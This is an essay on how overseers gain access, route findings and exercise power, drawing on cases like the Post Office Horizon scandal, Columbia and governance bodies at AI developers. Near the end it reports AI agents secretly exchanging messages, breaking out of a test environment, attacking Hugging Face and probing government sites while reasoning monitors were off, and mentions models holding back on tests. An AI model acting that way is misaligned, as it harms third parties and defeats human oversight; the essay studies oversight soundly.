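Nobody knows how much each increase in access improves an audit. Olken varied the chance of an audit, and the Gujarat experiment varied how auditors were assigned and paid. Neither compared auditors who had more access with auditors who had less.

Sending in two overseers separately and comparing their lists can measure how thorough they are, but it can't account for problems hidden from both. Suppose an internal auditor finds 40 problems at the brake maker and an inspector finds 30, of which 20 are also on the auditor's list. The inspector caught half of the problems the auditor found, so she probably catches about half of all problems, which suggests a total of 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. But if management keeps another 40 problems in a database that neither of them can open, the estimate is still 60 when the true total is 100.

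A better test would plant a known number of false records, say 20 at each of 90 factories that had agreed to take part. Management would choose what the auditor sees at 30 factories, the auditor would draw a random sample from the company's list at another 30, and she would have her own login to every system at the rest. The researchers would have to reward managers when the false records went unnoticed, because managers would otherwise have no reason to filter anything. If auditors found 2 of the 20 records when management chose, 11 with random sampling and 12 with a login, a regulator would know that random selection mattered much more than the login. If they found 19 with a login, companies would have a harder time arguing that it was unnecessary.

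The answer would probably differ between industries, and researchers can only plant the kinds of problem they have thought of. A test with false brake records would reveal little about a case like MCAS, where the documents existed but it was hard to know which ones to read. To study that difficulty, researchers could give several teams of engineers the same certification file, containing a known design flaw, and tell only some of the teams what had changed since the previous model.

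## Where findings go and who can block them

An auditor can draw a random sample, read the raw records and reach a sound conclusion, yet still achieve nothing, because she has to report the finding to someone who may have reasons to suppress it.

Suppose the brake maker's rules require a heat test on every batch, because a brake that works when cold can fade on a long descent. The company's auditor compares the production log with the test rig's own log and discovers that the night shift has skipped the test for six weeks. The head of production told the shift to skip it to meet a delivery date. The factory ships 2,000 brakes a week.

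### Three routes for one finding

The auditor would normally send a draft to the manager responsible, in this case the head of production. This is sensible because he may know that another plant ran the tests, in which case she has no finding. But he can also stop the report by promising to restart the tests if she drops the matter. He can soften it by saying that "skipped" is unfair and proposing "test documentation was incomplete for some batches" instead. Or he can delay it by asking her to check three more weeks of records, and while she does, the factory ships 6,000 more brakes. An honest manager might make any of these requests, so she can't easily tell whether he is acting in good faith.

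She could go to the audit committee instead. The head of production cannot edit her report there, but other people handle it before the committee sees it. An official who prepares the committee's papers may cut it to a paragraph, and a company lawyer may advise her to present it orally. At Danske Bank, the lawyers' "full list" of a whistleblower's allegations left some of them out. Her report can also be delayed without anyone blocking it, because the committee meets only once a quarter. If she finishes on January 10 and the committee meets on March 21, the factory ships 20,000 brakes in between. If the directors then ask managers to report back in June, the factory ships another 26,000 by then.

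Her third option is an outside body, such as a product safety regulator. The company can try to stop her by citing a confidentiality clause or claiming legal privilege, which protects communications between a client and its lawyers. The regulator may take months to reach her complaint. It may also ask the company to comment, which sends the finding back to the head of production. Something similar happened at Enron, which gave Sherron Watkins's letter to a law firm that had worked on the deals she criticized. But once a regulator with legal powers decides to act, the company's managers cannot overrule it.

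Whether findings go directly to the committee or through management first matters a good deal. Suppose the head of production passes on 40 percent of the findings he receives, and the committee acts on half of those it sees. If every finding has to go through him, the committee acts on 20 percent. If the auditor copies the committee in from the start, it acts on 50 percent. If she also copies in a regulator that acts on 30 percent of complaints, the chance that at least one of the two bodies acts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 percent, provided they decide independently. They may not, since both will probably hear the same explanation from the company.

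### Five powers

What happens next depends on the powers the overseer has.

| Power | What the overseer can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | Ignore it without saying so |
| Escalate | Take the finding to someone more senior | Brief that person first |
| Publish | Show the finding to outsiders without permission | Dispute it |
| Require an answer | Oblige the recipient to reply in writing, with reasons, by a deadline | Send an empty reply |
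| Stop work | Halt the activity until someone resolves the problem | Press for an exemption, or appeal |

Internal auditors can advise and escalate, and inspectors general can also publish their findings. Outside evaluators of AI models are still negotiating with developers for the right to publish. A less familiar power is the power to require an answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to act. But when it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must by law reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Under a similar rule at the brake maker, the head of production would have to sign a statement that he had decided to keep skipping the heat test, which few managers would want to do.

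### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The board could only advise. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, so advice alone can sometimes be enough.

In 2022, after about a year of discussion, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never reviewed a plan to use them in schools. It objected publicly, and Smith paused the project within days. Nine members, most of the board, resigned anyway, writing that they had pleaded with the company to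 pull back before the announcement.

The public objection seems to have achieved more than the vote did, although many other people criticized the plan too. But resigning in protest removes the people who were willing to object. The board's earlier success did not last. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

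### The Post Office and Second Sight

Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the UK's government-owned Post Office. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025).

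In 2012 several members of Parliament and a campaign group led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, won an independent review. According to Post Office's *Closing Submissions* (2024) to the later public inquiry, the company had planned to hire Deloitte until the MP James Arbuthnot asked for a smaller firm. The MPs and the Post Office settled on Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, and the Post Office paid the firm's fees.

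Second Sight started with better terms than most overseers get. Ian Henderson, one of its two main investigators, recalls in *First Witness Statement of Ian Rutherford Henderson* (2024) that the terms promised unrestricted access to documents, including legally privileged ones, and no limit on the scope of the work.

Henderson says that in September 2012 Fujitsu's lead Horizon engineer told him its staff could connect to a branch terminal and make entries that looked exactly like the subpostmaster's own. If so, a prosecutor could not be sure who had made a false entry. Henderson told two senior Post Office managers, who firmly told him he was mistaken. He decided to gather more evidence, partly because he thought pressing the point might get his firm sacked. He asked for the emails of Post Office staff who worked at Fujitsu's office but never received them.

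The finding was therefore missing from Second Sight's *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system* (2013), which mentioned remote entries only as an allegation by subpostmasters. The report described two software defects that had affected 76 branches, and it criticized the Post Office for seeking to recover missing money before establishing why it was missing. But its first preliminary conclusion was that Second Sight had so far found no evidence of "system wide (systemic) problems" with the software.

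Henderson meant that no fault affected the whole system. The campaigners used "systemic" to mean "caused by the system", and the two defects were systemic in that sense. The Post Office could quote the sentence in its defence for years, so the word "systemic" probably softened the finding more than any editing by management did.

The directors heard an even softer version. According to the minutes of their meeting on July 1, 2013, a week before the report came out, the chief executive told them that the review had found no systemic issues. The minutes (Post Office, 2013) also record her assurance that the company had dealt with two known "anomalies" and that no subpostmaster was out of pocket as a result. Second Sight reported that one of the defects had apparently led the company to ask branches to make good incorrect amounts.

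Susan Crichton, the company's chief lawyer, had managed the review and wrote a paper on it for the next board meeting. The directors kept her waiting outside for an hour, then told her they did not need her. The chair, Alice Perkins, described a later conversation with Crichton in a private note, Post Office's *AP meeting with Susan Crichton* (2013). Perkins complained that the board had been "unsighted" and that Crichton's paper was "bland", which suggests that the directors had not been fully informed. But much of the note is about control. Perkins thought the company should have seen the draft earlier than the Friday before its Monday publication, and she wanted to limit Second Sight to the 47 cases it already had.

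In closing statements to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the company's lawyer conceded that executives had been defensive about the report from the start and that the board had failed to scrutinize it properly. The lawyer also described junior employees who did not feel able to raise problems with their superiors.

Other findings did not fully reach the same board. In July 2013 an outside barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that the Fujitsu engineer who had been a key prosecution witness had not disclosed problems he knew about. The Post Office's lawyers never gave the board this advice because, the Post Office says, they failed to see how significant it was. A lawyer for the victims told the inquiry that it should have gone without delay to the board and to the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice, the Law Gazette reported. In 2014 Deloitte warned that Fujitsu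 could in theory replace stored transactions. The Post Office accepts that managers summarized this warning poorly for the directors, some of whom could not say whether they had read the full briefing.

### How Second Sight's contract ended

The interim report led the Post Office to set up a scheme to review and mediate complaints. The scheme accepted 136 cases, which Second Sight investigated. According to BBC News, Crichton told the inquiry that when she left the Post Office later in 2013, she made it clear that no more prosecutions should rely on Horizon evidence.

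But the Post Office began refusing to give Second Sight the kind of legal files it had earlier handed over. Henderson had seen about ten complete files, and he thought at least two showed that prosecutors had withheld evidence helpful to the defence. In one, the Post Office's investigator had found no evidence of theft by subpostmistress Jo Hamilton, but the Post Office then charged her with theft. Henderson says the acting head of legal warned him that the company would sue if he harmed it by breaking his confidentiality agreement, and that he could not afford the legal fees.

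In February 2015 Henderson got around the threat by sending his concerns to a parliamentary committee, because the law protects evidence to Parliament from lawsuits. On March 10 the Post Office closed the scheme's working group and gave Second Sight notice, saying it had agreed to mediate all the remaining cases. Henderson believes it did this because Second Sight was getting too close to the truth. Second Sight had just started to ask whether nearly £1.2 million that the Post Office had moved from a holding account into its profits since 2010 belonged to subpostmasters.

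Second Sight finished its last report that April. It concluded that Fujitsu or the Post Office had been able to alter branch records without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and it listed the documents the Post Office had refused to provide. In July the Post Office demanded that Second Sight return its documents and destroy all copies within seven days. Henderson was allowed to keep a list of about 34,000 of them, and he later gave that list to the inquiry and the police.

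The Post Office now accepts that its public statements about remote access were misleading, though it says Fujitsu had assured it that such access was impossible. It also accepts that the full facts came out only when Bates and other subpostmasters sued. The High Court ruled in their favour in December 2019, seven years after Henderson's conversation with the engineer. A court can order a company to produce documents, whereas Second Sight could only keep asking and complain to MPs. The MPs' involvement still mattered, because the Post Office probably would not have published the interim report if it had been Second Sight's only client.

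### What the public inquiry has reported

In July 2025, the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, mostly on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, and concluded that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. By September 30, 2026, subpostmasters had received about £1.7 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

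Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the five volumes on who did what had still not appeared at the end of November 2026. The police will set out their timetable after reading them. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) blames the delay mostly on the volume of evidence. But the law also requires him, even as a judge, to send his draft findings to everyone he intends to criticize and to consider their replies, which is fair to people who may have a good answer.

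His legal powers are also limited. Jane MacLeod, the general counsel who handed Second Sight its notice, lives in Australia and declined to testify in person, and the inquiry could not compel her. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the solicitors' regulator has since brought a disciplinary case against her over this.

### NASA's technical authority

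The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and the managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

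The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. Investigators had expected a vigorous safety system but found one that resembled the "silent safety" system behind the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. That earlier system had lacked staff, money, independence and authority. At the time of the Columbia accident, the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also approve exceptions to its technical standards.

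The board therefore asked for an independent technical authority, whose proposed powers Spaceflight Now reprinted. Only the authority would grant exceptions to technical standards and decide what counted as an abnormal event, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The power to decide what was abnormal was perhaps the most important, because no one has to grant an exception for a problem that managers have classed as routine.

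NASA set up a weaker arrangement. In 2003 it created an engineering and safety centre whose specialists run their own tests, and in 2005 it gave its chief engineer technical authority. The shuttle Discovery flew that July, after an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before launch, according to BTW Media. A large piece of foam came off Discovery's tank, as one had on Columbia.

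NASA then spread the authority across its field centres, with separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Engineers in these lines work alongside a programme but answer to people outside it. If they disagree with the programme manager, they can take the dispute as far as NASA's administrator, who is also responsible for the budget and the schedule.

This system was tested in June 2006, at the review before Discovery's next launch, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against flying because of the risk from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait at the space station for rescue. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. This doesn't show that he was right, since shuttles had returned safely many times after losing foam before Columbia.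 But Griffin heard the objection before the launch and had to answer it and take responsibility by name, whereas the concerns of the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing never reached the top of the agency.

### Publishing audits in Brazil

Griffin could overrule his safety chief without asking anyone outside NASA. Publishing findings brings in outsiders, and there is good evidence from Brazil on when that helps. In 2003 the federal government there began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the results online and gave them to the media.

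Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose first-term mayors could run again in October 2004. The lottery had picked some of these municipalities for an audit before the election and others only afterwards. Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare mayors whose audits were equally bad but whose voters differed in whether they had seen the findings before voting.

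On average, the audits made little difference to whether mayors were re-elected. But where auditors had reported two violations linked to corruption, publishing the findings before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points where there was a local radio station. Where auditors found no corruption and there was a local station, publication raised the mayor's chance by about 17 points. Well-run organizations therefore have a reason to want their audits published.

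Brazilian voters could easily act on what they learned from audits, whereas customers of audit firms apparently did not react to the American audit regulator's published inspection reports. Fear of prosecution also seems to matter more than voters. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a later study of the Brazilian programme, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 8 percent less corruption in municipalities that auditors had visited before, and attributed most of the drop to mayors' fear of legal penalties.

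### Whether publication makes people less candid

Staff may tell an auditor less if they expect their words to be published. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found more conformity too, especially among newer members, but also found that those members came to meetings better prepared.

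The loss of candour is therefore real, but it comes from publishing who said what. An overseer can usually publish her conclusion without naming the people who helped her reach it. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation, but the law bars it from releasing the recording. NASA lets pilots report their own mistakes confidentially and removes their names before it shares the reports. Post Office staff kept quiet even though the company was very secretive, so secrecy does not guarantee candour.

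A published finding can also be wrong, and a correction rarely gets as much attention. The company should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to check the facts before publication, and its reply should be printed beside the finding. This would catch most mistakes without letting managers delay the report.

### Whether an overseer should be able to stop work

Giving internal auditors the power to stop work would draw them into management decisions, which they try to stay out of. If the brake maker's auditor can halt the line, the head of production will ask her for exceptions. If she lets him skip the heat test on an urgent batch, she can't audit that decision impartially. The technical authority that the Columbia investigators wanted would have had the same conflict, since it would have both granted exceptions and verified that the shuttle was ready. That may be why they also asked for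 a separate, independent safety programme.

An overseer who gets the blame for accidents but not for delays also has a reason to block too much work. Making her responsible for the schedule would remove that reason, but it would put her in the same position as the space shuttle's managers, who had to weigh safety against the schedule.

A short halt avoids much of the problem. The auditor could hold shipments for seven days, during which the audit committee would have to meet and either extend or lift the halt, giving written reasons. The directors would make the decision, so she could still audit it afterwards. A false alarm would keep 2,000 brakes in the warehouse for a week, whereas under the quarterly timetable the factory ships 46,000 before the managers have to report back. If she raised false alarms often, the directors would start lifting her halts without reading her reasons, so she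 would need to save the power for something like the heat test.

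## Boards, safety committees and internal audit at AI developers

A committee of directors at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, can stop the release of an AI model. This power is stronger than the one the brake maker's auditor would get, because it has no seven-day limit. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used an even bigger power when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in his job five days later.

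Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have oversight bodies of this kind. Most of these bodies have considerable authority on paper, but their independence is less consistent. Their weakest point is usually access to information, because part-time directors and trustees learn about the company's models mainly from the people who build them.

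### Why AI developers are a hard case

AI developers mostly write the standards that an auditor would hold them to, in safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards each one requires. In 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had promised an update, but at that point an auditor would have had no standard to check Astra's safeguards against.

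Few people can judge the evidence either. When a model fails a test of whether it can break into a computer network, it may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor instructions, or it may have recognized the test and held back. Most of the people who could tell these explanations apart work for a developer or used to. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, led research at the company until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of the body that oversees Anthropic, a rival developer. He may be an excellent overseer, but his appointment means the US government's AI testing centre, which he also advises, can no longer use his expertise on OpenAI matters or any model evaluations.

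Much of the evidence also concerns models that nobody outside the company has used. Directors of a brake manufacturer can learn about faults from customer returns, a source independent of the factory's managers. An unreleased model has no customers, though the company's own staff may already be using it for research. Developers also have good reason to restrict access, since a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without any safeguards.

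### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, benefits humanity. The board was unusually well insulated from shareholders. Investors had no seats, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

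On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In their statement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples.

Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times misinformed it about the company's safety processes. If she was right, the directors had the legal power to run the company but lacked information they needed to oversee it.

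OpenAI's three outside directors had no auditor to turn to. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had written them a 52-page memo about Altman. It relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked every claim with the people involved. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He also said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

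OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop employees from leaving with him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost that chance if the company collapsed. The directors still gave the staff no evidence that might have changed their minds. Altman returned, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on it.

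Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the outside investigation promised when Altman returned. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the company's finances or what it had told investors. They concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

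The inquiry looks more thorough than the one Enron commissioned from its own lawyers, and the directors who ordered it had not taken part in Altman's dismissal. But they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed Toner's account against Altman's.

More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit went to trial. Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the board acted. Former directors also criticized Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The jury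 sided with Altman over Musk, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it did not rule on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

The testimony makes it more likely that the directors had real grounds, but it also makes their method look worse. If two senior executives had worried for months, an overseer with access to both could have collected and checked the evidence before the vote. That might not have persuaded 700 employees, but the directors would have had evidence to show them.

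### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September it became an independent board committee, without him. The Decoder lists its members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

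The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, they could have challenged the change, and both set conditions. Most of the detail is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

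OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, rather than to the company. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so it can act on risks the thresholds don't cover. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

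The attorneys general of California and Delaware are told about changes but cannot veto them. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) mentions advance notice of significant changes in governance. Notice did little for the inspectors general, but OpenAI may have more reason to stay on good terms with a state attorney general than a president does.

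The agreement does less to improve the committee's access to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given on AI safety, so anything that managers leave out of the directors' papers may not reach him either.

Under a less noticed clause, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. In principle, Kolter's committee could use this clause to get a team of engineers with direct access to test results. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures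 safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

The committee would probably benefit more from its own staff than from extra authority. It can already halt a release, but it depends on the company's researchers to learn of any danger.

### Directors on both boards

The independence of OpenAI's safety committee depends on the nonprofit's directors, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only exception. OpenAI said it wanted this overlap so that the mission and commercial success would "advance together" and to avoid fragmented governance. If the nonprofit and the company disagreed about how many engineers the committee needed, most of the people deciding for the nonprofit would also be directors of the company.

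The memorandum set a one-year deadline for a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. The OpenAI Foundation praised their experience of leading global institutions. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website.

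The OpenAI Foundation then announced that Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the safety committee, and only observe the company's board. This probably meets the requirement, although the memorandum describes a "current" director moving over, not a new one joining. He also brings the committee technical knowledge that it badly needed. Unusually for a new director, he wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

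### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also often caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no resistance. This is the best evidence that the committee's power to delay models is real, although it comes from the committee's own chair. He did not say in that testimony which models were involved or what the concerns were, so it's hard to tell whether the committee found serious problems or only needed more time for its review.

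On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, describes several earlier warnings. AI agents that were supposed to be working separately had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later.

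Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but critics cite a Reuters report that the company took about a week to notice. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on these tests, so at least some of the evidence did not reach even its own safety staff in time. A right to receive whatever the directors receive is of little use when the company's own staff don't have the evidence.

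The incident also happened during testing, while the committee's best-known power is over releases. Its mandate also covers safety practices in model development, so it could presumably have demanded better containment. But OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, so outsiders can't tell how far that right extends to training and testing.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls, and Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that the committee had oversight of the company's review. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training again in September after agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It is not clear whether the committee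 asked for either pause.

Meanwhile, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new arrangement may work just as well, but a part-time committee relies on staff for information, and it has fewer people to call when a specialist team disappears. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first annual public report when and how the committee had used its powers. Listing the dates and reasons would take the company little effort.

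### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares whose main use is to elect directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

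The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined them. The Trust itself cannot dismiss the chief executive or block a model. It works through the directors it elects, so even determined trustees might need some time to change the company's course.

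Shareholders can also change the Trust. Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority do so without the trustees' consent, and the share of votes required rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic defended this as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental arrangement. It's a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the Trust least secure when safety would cost shareholders a great deal of money, which is the situation the Trust exists for. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 without any such clause, so the legal text may matter less than whether staff and investors would support the trustees.

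Anthropic publishes risk reports about its models under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Signal and Syntax (2026), a news digest, reported that version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4, from July, has separate parts on selecting reviewers, on their timing and access, and on what their reviews contain (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

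This arrangement is probably more useful than it sounds, because the trustees can't easily judge a test for dangerous capabilities themselves but can now send in somebody who can. It resembles the British system in which a bank nominates an expert and the regulator approves the choice. Unlike the regulator, though, the trustees have no legal powers over Anthropic and see only one company. Who draws up the list of candidates matters a good deal, because if managers do, the trustees can reject a bad reviewer but may never hear of a better one.

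### Google DeepMind and others

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its leaders answer to Google's management and Alphabet's board. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, but Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles.

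Meta's board can dismiss the chief executive, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who tried to remove him. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. None of these companies has a body with the formal power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to overrule management on safety grounds, so the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their gaps, are the strongest in the industry.

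### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023; published in *Risk Analysis*, 2024), Schuett argues that developers' boards need internal audit as the profession defines it, the third line of the Three Lines Model. A risk officer would tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the chief auditor would advise the board on how far to trust the risk officer's method.

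He expects three benefits. First, auditors could find weak practices. The researchers who build a model often also test it during training, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in when the researchers discuss the results, look for abilities that nobody has tested, and compare the list of tests with those of other developers. They could also check whether the company keeps its own promises. Safety frameworks commit developers to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is extremely costly, so the people involved have "strong incentives" to conclude that the safeguards are fine.

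Auditors could also give directors information that does not come from management. Schuett uses the 2023 crisis as his example, but says it is difficult to tell what an internal audit team would have changed. Finally, auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not want to publish the details, which could themselves be harmful, and an auditor can take them to the board privately. At Danske Bank, though, internal audit passed on a false assurance that the bank had investigated every allegation, so employees would need some reason to trust this channel.

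Schuett describes three limits of internal audit. It adds friction, and might have delayed the release of GPT-4 by weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety work. He thinks such a delay could be in the company's interest, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. Managers may also capture the auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. Finally, the benefits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both AI and auditing.

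The last limit seems the most serious. Abbott and colleagues found that internal audit improved financial reporting only where it was both competent and independent. An AI developer that copied the profession's reporting lines but hired auditors who could not interpret test results might benefit little. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. He also thinks governments will eventually have to regulate developers and may need to require internal audit, because voluntary adoption is unreliable.

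### How an audit team might work

Schuett left the practical design to others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues took it up in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), which covers what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see. They had a legal reason to work on this, since the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to assign responsibility for assurance about how they handle the most serious risks.

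Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether dangerous-capability tests and filters on harmful output work | Fast | High |
| System | Protection of model weights, access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who approves a release, what the board sees, whether the company follows its framework | Slowest | Low |

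The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is persuasive. A governance audit needs mostly interviews and documents, and the rules for approving a release change less often than the models do. But a governance audit alone can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had written policies for handling security risks but left a known flaw unpatched, which hackers exploited in 2017. The Hugging Face attack came mostly through system-level failures, and an auditor working at that level might have asked whether the monitors were running.

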